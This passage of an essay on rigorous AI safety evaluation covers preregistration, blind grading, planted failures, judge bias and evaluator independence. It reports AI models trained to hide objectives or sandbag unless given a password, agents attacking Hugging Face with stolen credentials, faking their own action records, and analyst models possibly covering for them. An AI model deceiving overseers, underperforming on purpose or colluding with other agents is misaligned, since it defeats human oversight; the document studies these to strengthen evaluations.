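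To see how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules produced 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that showed the effect and truthfully report that it held across three model families.

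Nearly all the choices on Vaccaro's list also arise in a safety evaluation. In psychology, preregistration mainly guards against false positives, because researchers usually want to find an effect. But a developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, so a plan for a safety evaluation has to set a minimum amount of effort as well as limit the testers' freedom.

Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose what they tried before registering. Someone could test fifteen prompts, then register the one that gave the expected answer as if it were the only one. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration is therefore of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that researchers need some other restraint because repetition is so cheap.

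Preregistering a plan probably helps honest testers who would otherwise fool themselves, but does much less about testers who run everything privately first. Those private runs can be easier to detect in a safety evaluation than in most psychology studies, because the model usually runs on the developer's own computers, which can record every run. An auditor with access to complete logs could check whether testing began before registration.

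Another problem is that testers can't list the best prompts and tools in advance, because finding them is a large part of the work. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a way round this for a different kind of AI research, predicting outcomes from data. Researchers register twice. Before training a model, they state the problem, the data and the measure of success. After finishing the model but before trying it on the test data, they register the method and note any changes to the original plan.

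A dangerous-capability test could work the same way. The testers would first register the harm they are looking for, the threshold and the minimum effort. They would then develop prompts and tools freely on a set of practice tasks, and register the finished set-up before running the tasks that count.

Hofman and colleagues tried their preregistration form on six PhD students in machine learning. In interviews afterwards, three described responding to a disappointing test score in ways that would reuse the test data, which the procedure is meant to prevent. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is. But these were trained researchers who had just filled in the form, so developers shouldn't assume their staff will understand its purpose without being taught.

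The proposal closest to current safety evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. One of its 28 criteria concerns preregistration. A developer must state what evidence could have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

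Under a literal reading of STREAM, a developer can earn full credit by stating that it registered nothing. This makes some sense because STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A reader who knows there was no plan can at least discount the conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a hypothetical developer that sends its rule to the British and American government testing bodies before the evaluation starts. Under the rule, the developer will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include that the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests, that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and that red teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

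An outsider could immediately object that under this rule, a model that greatly improved novices' performance and had almost no working safeguards might keep the lower rating because it met only two of the five conditions. This objection is worth debating before the tests, when nobody knows which side will favour the developer.

### Sixty tasks and one faulty success

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 hacking tasks. The model passes, meaning that it counts as below the threshold, only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 20%. With $k$ successes, the exact upper bound is the success rate $p$ at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of managing $k$ or fewer:

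$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{60}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{60-i} = 0.025$$

Everything depends on the sixth success:

| Result | Success rate | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 60 tasks | 8.3% | 18.4% | Pass |
| 6 successes in 60 tasks | 10.0% | 20.5% | Fail |
| 5 successes in 59 tasks | 8.5% | 18.7% | Pass |

Say the model succeeds on six of 60 tasks. The team expected a pass, so it studies the six successes and finds that the model read the answer to one task in a file somebody left behind. The team discards that task, which leaves five successes in 59, and the model passes.

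The team may be right about that task, but nobody has examined the 54 failures. If a crashed tool caused one of them, and the model succeeds when the team repeats that task, the score becomes six out of 59. The upper bound is then 20.8% and the model fails the evaluation again, so the verdict depends on which results the team checked for faults.

The advantage grows if the team can discard more tasks. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about a 1% chance of passing under the original rule. That chance rises to about 13% if its testers can find a reason to discard up to three successes whenever that would help it pass.

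The choice of interval can also change the verdict. The formula above leaves 2.5% at each end of the range. A one-sided bound, which leaves 5% at one end, is just as defensible, and six successes would pass under it. With the rough approximation from introductory textbooks, seven would pass. A plan that specifies only "95% confidence" lets the developer choose among these methods after seeing the score.

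This test also fails many models that are well below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 10% passes only about 44% of the time, because 60 tasks are too few to measure the rate precisely. A team with a failing score will therefore often be right to suspect that its model is below the threshold, which makes searching for a faulty success seem scientifically justified. The honest remedy is to use more tasks, and to decide how many before running the first one.

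A plan that closed these gaps might look like this:

| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings, with safeguards off |
| Elicitation budget | At least ten working days improving prompts and tools on 30 practice tasks, then one attempt per test task with up to 50 million tokens |
| Exclusions | Two reviewers check all 60 transcripts against a written list of faults. A faulty task gives way to the next task on a reserve list, whether the model succeeded or failed |
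| Stopping rule | The team runs all 60 tasks and calculates no score until the last one ends |
| Decision | With the exact two-sided 95% interval, the model passes if the upper end is below 20%. Otherwise the developer treats it as above the threshold |
| Retesting | One retest on 240 new tasks, with the first result still in the report |

Under this plan, the team can still throw out the success that came from the leftover file, but it must check the failures for faults just as carefully and have the model attempt a replacement task. The reviewers would do better still if they didn't know which runs had succeeded.

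The team could also write down the score it expects. This takes a minute and would let someone check later whether surprising results received more scrutiny than expected ones.

The choices in the plan are still matters of judgement. Ten days may be too few, and the tasks may not resemble a real attack. Registration lets critics challenge those choices before the result is known, but it doesn't ensure that the developer chooses well.

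### Do published safety frameworks count?

Leading developers already publish thresholds before they test their models, but a threshold is only part of a preregistered plan. Anthropic's policy doesn't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Even a numerical threshold can leave the decision open, as Anthropic's did when the company estimated that its research had sped up by just under a factor of two. Preregistering one sentence about who bears the burden of proof could have settled that decision.

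A developer can also rewrite its own framework. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted risks into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would serve as warning signs, by the time its models reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise when it revised the policy in October 2024. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by then the policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests.

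Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a rigorous process for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had kept the old versions on its website. The main list of changes didn't include the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

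The timing counts in Anthropic's favour. It made the change about seven months before the release, and Obsolete gives no evidence that a test result prompted it. A developer can also have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones were often guesses. But everyone who proposed or approved the change worked for the company or sat on its board. Medical researchers, by contrast, amend a registered trial in a registry that someone else runs, where anyone can compare the versions.

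Developers could keep the freedom to revise their thresholds and still give readers most of the benefit of preregistration. They would apply a new threshold only to models they hadn't begun to test. For any model already in testing, they would report the verdict under both the old threshold and the new one, so that readers could see whether the revision changed the result.

### Can anyone preregister red teaming?

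Red teaming is exploratory because red teamers don't know in advance which attacks will succeed. It would make no sense to ignore a successful attack just because it wasn't in the preregistered plan.

Preregistration doesn't require evaluators to discard findings they didn't predict. Scientists distrust exploratory findings because a pattern found by accident may be due to chance. Chance is a minor worry when a red teamer stumbles on a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because anyone with access can run the prompt again. One confirmed success proves that the safeguards can fail, even if nobody predicted it.

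A lack of successes is different, because its value depends on how hard the red team tried. So the plan should restrict what counts as a pass, but not how the red team searches. The developer would register how many people will attack the model, for how many hours, with what access, and what they must achieve for an attack to count. The red team could try anything and go on longer than planned, but if it stopped early, the developer couldn't call the result a pass.

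Some evidence suggests that planning research in advance need not make it less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed registered reports and ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The study covered only 29 registered reports, all in psychology and neuroscience, so it provides little evidence about people whose job is to make AI systems fail.

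### Models that change during testing

A developer may retrain a model several times between the first test and the release, so a plan tied to one version can be out of date within days. Vaccaro suggests registering rules for adjusting the evaluation instead of one fixed design. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers lengthen the context by a stated amount if a pilot shows accuracy below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy is above 90%.

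The developer of a frontier model could register which changes require which tests. Any further training might require repeating every capability test, while a new filter on the model's answers might require repeating only the safeguard tests. Retesting would be expensive, and developers would be tempted to call most changes minor, which is a reason to write the list before anyone is waiting for a launch.

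The report should also cover every version the developer tested. In the 60-task example, a model exactly at the threshold had about a 1% chance of passing. If the developer tested ten equally capable versions with independent results, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 11%. A reader who saw only a passing version's score could not tell that the other nine had been tested.

### Sealed plans

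An attacker might learn from a public plan for a test of biological weapons skills which steps experts consider hardest. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. A developer's staff might train a model, deliberately or not, to do badly on tasks they knew would be in the test.

Most of the plan can be public without these problems, because the harm in question, the number of tasks, the minimum effort, the rules for exclusions and the decision rule give an attacker little help. The developer could seal the tasks, answers and prompts. Hofman and colleagues note that registration services such as OSF and AsPredicted already let researchers register a dated plan and keep it private until they choose to release it.

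A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed part. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the text, and changing even one letter would produce a different string. When the developer later shows someone the sealed part, that person can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing has changed.

Neither method stops a developer from sealing five plans, each with a different threshold or set of exclusions, and later revealing the one that its model passed. Someone outside the company has to know how many plans exist, so a third party should hold the sealed plans and accept only one for each test of each model, with any amendments dated.

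McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then contribute a statement to the developer's report. For a sealed plan, the third party could state when it received the plan, whether the developer followed it, and whether any departure changed the verdict, without revealing anything about the tasks.

The third party should also be able to reject a bad plan. Edinburgh's parapsychologists sent almost every submission back, usually to settle an ambiguity or fill a gap, and AI developers' first attempts would probably be no better. But only biologists can properly review plans for biology tests. A third party without them could still count the plans and record when each was registered. This would catch a developer that moved its threshold after the test, but not one that registered a test its model was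 sure to pass.

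## Can graders and testers be kept from knowing which result is wanted?

A developer can usually hide from graders which model wrote an answer, so they can't tell which grade the company would prefer. Testers are harder to blind, because they may work with one model for weeks, and every employee knows the company would like a pass. But someone can plant known failures in the real material and count how many the team finds, which measures how well the team searches, whatever its members expect. Language models now do much of the grading and are easier to blind than people, but it is unclear how far a developer can trust its own model to judge its other models.

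### What other fields hide

Physicists who measure a quantity that others have already measured know roughly what answer to expect, and may keep looking for mistakes until they get it. Some physicists use blind analysis to prevent this, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in an essay in *Nature*, called for its wider use. A computer adds noise or a fixed error to the data, or scrambles the labels, and the researchers see the true result only after they have finished the analysis. They may do more work afterwards, but MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

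An experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, used this method to measure how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, behave in a magnetic field. The result depended on precise timing, so the physicists used a clock that ran at slightly the wrong frequency. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency. The range given for the clock in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) implies an error of at least 25 parts per million, about 200 times the uncertainty in the final result. A physicist who fixed a bug could see that the result had changed, but not whether it was now closer to the expected value.

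Each analysis group also added its own secret offset, which software calculated from a phrase the group chose. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that the groups switched to a shared offset after finishing their checks, so they could compare answers without knowing the true one. They removed the last offsets only after deciding to publish.

Someone has to know what the blinding hides, and that person shouldn't do the analysis. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) reports that physicists at a Japanese accelerator barred both the person who wrote the blinding program and the person who held its password from analysing the data.

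Blinding could be dangerous in a drug trial if it kept everyone from noticing that a treatment was harming patients. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, which can see each treatment group's results as they come in and recommend stopping the trial early, while the investigators stay blind. MacCoun gave much the same answer to medical researchers who objected that blind analysis would put patients at risk.

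Forensic laboratories can use blind proficiency tests, in which a manager slips an invented case with a known answer into an examiner's ordinary work. They can also give examiners information in stages. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and hears about a confession afterwards or not at all. The misleading context that led examiners to reverse their own earlier decisions would then arrive too late to affect what they had recorded.

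| Method | What it hides | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | The true result | The analysts | They have finished the analysis, or agreed to publish |
| Data monitoring committee | Results for each treatment group | The investigators | The trial ends |
| Blind proficiency test | Which case is a test | The examiner | The examiner has reported a conclusion |
| Staged disclosure | The suspect's print and the facts of the case | The examiner | The examiner has recorded the features of the evidence |

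### Blind grading for an AI model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model misleads users more often than the last one did. A blind procedure could go like this:

1. A coordinator who will not grade anything collects transcripts of the new model, the old model and perhaps a competitor's model doing the same tasks.
2. Software replaces model names, version numbers and dates with random codes, and deletes anything about what the scores will decide.
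3. The coordinator adds some transcripts with known failures, and some harmless ones that look suspicious.
4. Graders mark the whole pile in random order and settle their disagreements.
5. Someone outside the company, who has held the key to the codes, releases it once the grades are final. The report labels any later change as post-blind.

Mixing transcripts from different models matters as much as replacing the models' names with codes. If graders received only the new model's transcripts, they would know which model produced them even without a name. When the transcripts are mixed, a lenient grader is lenient to every model, so the comparison between models stays roughly intact.

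An evaluation should also have an equivalent of a drug trial's monitoring committee, one person who sees everything unblinded and takes no part in the grading. If a transcript shows a model breaking into a real computer system, that person has to act the same day.

Graders may still recognise a model by its style, and perhaps even by its choice of content. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, without writing any text. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The coordinator should therefore ask graders at the end to guess which model wrote each transcript. If they do much better than chance, the blinding was incomplete, and the coordinator should say so in the report.

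Blinding works less well for the people who do the elicitation, because they need to know a model well to get the most out of it and will soon work out whether it is the new one. A coordinator could give them two or three models under code names, one of which has had extra training in the dangerous skill. They would then know that at least one model had a dangerous capability to find, which would give them a reason to keep trying after a first low score.

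None of this is technically hard, so the main obstacle is probably motivation. MacCoun and Perlmutter worried that investigators would have little incentive to adopt a method that made desirable results harder to produce. They also wanted researchers to test whether blinding works. Nobody seems to have measured how much it changes the results of AI safety evaluations. The best reason to expect a benefit comes from medicine, where assessors who knew which patients had received a treatment exaggerated its effect.

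### Estimating what the team missed

A model may pass only because the search for failures was poor. Planting known failures lets the developer estimate what fraction of failures its search misses.

Say a coordinator hides 20 known failures in a large pile of transcripts. The graders find 15 of them, along with 30 real failures. If they catch real failures at the same rate as planted ones, 75%, the pile originally held about

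$$\frac{30}{15/20} = 40$$

real failures, and the graders missed about ten.

That estimate is rough. With only 20 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%, so the graders might have missed anywhere from 3 to 29 real failures. Planting 100 would make the range much narrower.

If the graders find no real failures, the formula gives zero however badly they searched, but the catch rate still shows how likely they were to miss a given number of failures. With a 75% catch rate, they would miss all of three real failures less than 2% of the time. With a 25% catch rate, they would miss even ten real failures about 6% of the time.

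The weak point is the assumption that planted and real failures are equally hard to find. People plant the failures they can imagine, which are likely to be the ones graders look for. If the graders in the example caught only 40% of the real failures, they missed 45 rather than ten. Past failures that the company discovered by accident, perhaps months after a test had missed them, would be better to plant than invented ones.

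Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unplanned version of this check. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and had found three. The search missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

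Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4$). The four were also alike, since all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider scan. A much harder test would use a few dozen varied cases, planted by someone who didn't reveal where they were.

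### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers taught Claude 52 invented quirks of reward models, the automatic scorers that developers often use to rate a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. The researchers trained Claude to seek high scores even where people would prefer a different answer, and then to conceal this when anyone asked.

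Three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite a lot of effort. One technique that worked was having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant, and it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

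The low-access group had only one team, so its failure might be due to skill or luck. Lack of access is the more likely reason because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, the successful teams relied heavily on the training data. That reliance also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers had used training data to instill the objective, so the data contained clues to it. A bad tendency that arose by accident might not leave such clues.

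The game included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models for a blinded team of testers. Two simulated sandbagging, the deliberate hiding of ability, by underperforming on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, although the red team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

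The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

Hiding the answers from the testers made this failure visible. When the two teams later worked together knowing the answers, several other techniques looked promising. But Taylor and colleagues warned that success under those conditions was not strong evidence that the testers could have won. Some of the same caution probably applies to most research on detecting bad behaviour in models, because the researchers know which model is the bad one.

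The game involved one team of testers and a red team trying to fool them, so it can't provide a general detection rate. One practical result was that training an underperforming model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, which makes it an unreliable way to catch a model hiding its ability. A developer that only wants to know how dangerous the model could be doesn't need to know whether it was hiding its ability, as long as the training brings out the full ability.

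Marks told VentureBeat he hoped developers would use such games by giving a new model to the people best known for finding hidden goals. If they found none, he said, that would provide some assurance. The strength of that assurance depends on their record with planted goals, including how often they report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

### Separate teams in the same company

Developers can also hide the test from the people who build the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 model cards (its name for system cards) described assurance evaluations, which people outside the model development team ran to inform release decisions. The evaluators gave that team only high-level findings and withheld the prompts, so that nobody could train the model to do well on them.

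This separation usefully protects the test from the developers, but it hides nothing from the testers, so their own expectations can still influence them. They know which model is up for release and roughly when. They have the same employer and top management as the developers, and often own shares in the company. They have probably also heard for months how well the new model is turning out. Under the IEEE scheme, this is still only the internal arrangement.

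Developers can learn about a hidden test even from high-level findings. If they submit a new version every week and hear each time whether it passed, they will gradually learn what passes the test and eventually keep a version that suits it. The evaluators could limit this by restricting the number of attempts or using fresh prompts for the final one.

The company could blind its evaluators more thoroughly with little extra effort. It could send them several versions under code names, including last year's model and one with a planted failure, without saying which is the candidate for release. Someone who works on neither team would hold the key to the code names. Someone outside the company would be better, as in the muon experiment.

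### Language models as graders

Having people read millions of transcripts would be too expensive for any company, so language models do much of the grading. A model may favour its own answers or those of related models.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (models anyone can download) choose the better of two answers. Models judged answers from other models in their family, but never their own. In all four families, the judge from the same family preferred that family's answers more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

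The Qwen and Yi judges were about equally biased towards their own families' answers. If the researchers had only asked whether each judge preferred those answers to others, the Qwen judge would have looked heavily biased and the Yi judge almost fair. Qwen's answers were better, so a fair judge would also have picked them often, while Yi's were worse, which hid its judge's favouritism.

Other researchers have found little or no favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes about 90% of the self-preference in earlier studies to uncertainty. When a judge is unsure about a hard question, it picks more or less at random, and picking its own wrong answer then looks like self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test graded by several companies' models, shows no strong tendency for judges to pass models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written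 Text* (2026) reports no detectable scoring advantage for a judge's own model. Its title suggests that models may favour model-written text in general, and a panel of judges from different companies would not cancel out that bias.

Overall, the evidence suggests that any bias is small, probably a few points. That could matter for a model just below a threshold. Some of the judges' other faults are larger, and in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner 55% of the time. But favouritism is likely to help the developer, and there is no reason to expect an order effect to do so.

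Labels can lead judges to favour their own work when they otherwise wouldn't. Chae and colleagues first had the ten models rate each other's selections blind. Self-preference vanished after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between them, giving at least 81% of their ratings on every measure to just two neighbouring scores. The researchers then told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own", by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and it hardly mattered who had really made the selection.

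*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one experiment, seeing code as its own earlier turn made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction. Telling a model it had written something made little difference. The disagreement about labels may come from the tasks, since the quality of a story idea is much more a matter of taste than the safety of code. Either way, a developer can avoid bias from both labels and placement by having the grader work in a new conversation that doesn't mention the author.

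The prompt given to a model grader should also leave out what will happen as a result of the scores. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models judge whether 1,520 answers were safe. In some runs they added a notice that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of people. On the two sets of safety questions, each notice made each judge more lenient on average, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

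The largest shift came with the notice about release, which one might expect to make a judge stricter. One model's rate of flagging subtly harmful answers fell from 33% to 23%. The researchers' keyword search found no mention of the notice in the model's written reasoning, so a person checking that reasoning would have had no warning. However, another judge became slightly stricter about subtly harmful answers on one of the sets. All three judges were well behind the leading models of 2026, which may react differently.

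A language model can be easier to blind than an employee, who can't forget the launch date. In a new conversation, the model has only the information from its training and the prompt. A developer can therefore blind a model grader to the stakes about as well as possible by leaving them out of the prompt, provided that the transcripts don't reveal them.

### Investigating a developer with its own model

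In August 2026 METR had to rely on an AI grader that was far from independent while investigating how agents running OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had six days on site, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

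The investigators reported that the AI analysts made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

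The third problem was that the analysts might have been lying. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and METR thought that reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to cover for those agents. The investigators saw no specific instance of this but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the analysts' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

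None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient because the agents were its relatives. Any model might slip into the viewpoint of a transcript millions of tokens long. Investigators could test this by giving a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the two accounts. OpenAI might well refuse to send a competitor its models' unedited reasoning. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that objection, though it might struggle with material that GPT-5.6 Sol found difficult.

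METR did check some of the work by hand, and argued that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Some agents had learned to fake the record of their own actions, and the AI analysts found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts. But they missed a case the investigators knew about, in the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board the attackers used. That case served as an accidental test of the AI analysts, and METR concluded that the true number was somewhat higher than 96.

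With 50 known cases hidden in the pile, METR could have estimated how much higher. The method would also offer some protection against a dishonest analyst. Unless a model covering for other agents could tell planted cases from real ones, it would have to leave out both, and its low catch rate on the planted cases would reveal the omissions.

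## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters a lot in other industries. In the best experiment, researchers stopped factories in India from choosing and paying their pollution auditors and began checking the auditors' work. The auditors then reported far more truthfully. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI evaluators. In 2026 developers still choose most of the outsiders who test their unreleased models, and pay some of them. Evaluators who refuse the money still depend on developers for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

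### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and could hire someone else the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one group under the usual system for two years.

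For the other group, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid each auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee higher than the usual price. Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements (a back-check). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

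Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest people.

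Once the auditors reported more truthfully, the factories' emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no back-checks could still save time by inventing readings, and the higher fee may have paid for measurements that the old price didn't cover. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for changing only who pays.

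AI evaluations also differ from smokestack tests. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and get close to the right answer, but two good evaluators can disagree about whether a model's answers would help an attacker. Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory for a bad report, which is probably why the factories responded. Many AI evaluators also publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, so it would be surprising if they invented data on anything like the scale in Gujarat. They are more likely to give the developer the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

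### Pressure without fraud

Vehicle inspections show what can happen when customers choose among many inspectors. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Because the state limited what garages could charge, they had less room to compete on price, and some apparently competed on leniency instead.

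Having more evaluators may not make them independent of developers. CNBC (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, who expects an "influx of capital" into AI evaluation but fears that firms dependent on developers for revenue would start "rubber-stamping stuff". New firms would add skill and capacity, but if developers can choose freely among them, a strict evaluator becomes easier to avoid.

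Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The company-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

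Yet the company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, so careless execution is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the gap may not be bias, because companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. But a sponsor can also get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by publishing only its successes. An AI evaluator could likewise run every test properly and still help its client by agreeing to investigate only a narrow question.

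*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) explains how financial auditors can come to share a client's view without intending to, a process it calls moral seduction. An auditor who wants to keep a client finds the client's explanations slightly more convincing than a stranger would. Accepting one doubtful figure makes it awkward to reject a similar one the next year, and the auditor feels objective throughout. The paper presents a theory based on earlier psychological research and doesn't measure how often this happens. If the theory is right, punishing dishonesty won't be enough, because the auditors don't think they are being dishonest.

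A simple formula helps to separate the pressures. Let $F$ be the evaluator's fee for its next job, $a$ the chance of getting that job after a lenient report, and $b$ the chance after a critical one. Let $B$ be the other income the evaluator can expect to lose by being critical. If a back-check would expose unjustified leniency with probability $q$, at a cost of $L$ to the evaluator, then leniency is worth

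$$(a-b)F + B - qL$$

If the fee is $2 million and a critical report lowers the chance of another job from 90% to 60%, the first term is $600,000. If the evaluator also has $100 million of other business with the developer, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by two percentage points, $B$ is $2 million. The small risk to the other business then outweighs the risk to the evaluation contract. In Gujarat, the researchers made $a$ and $b$ equal and raised $q$.

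### Evaluators who take no payment

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money, so a developer that disliked one of its reports could not cut METR's budget. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also gets money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

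A developer could cut off METR's access to its models. Developers also give METR free tokens, in amounts METR calls significant, for evaluations, research and engineering. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work on nonpublic models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports, and METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. An evaluator can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but needs it to test an unreleased Claude or GPT model.

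This pressure has already affected a report. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they told Reuters that worries about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. METR took no payment for the investigation, so $F$ in the formula was zero, but future access was still at stake.

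The investigators deserve credit for that admission, since many evaluators would not have made it. It is also the best evidence that evaluators who refuse payment can still feel some pressure to please a developer.

### Accenture and Anthropic

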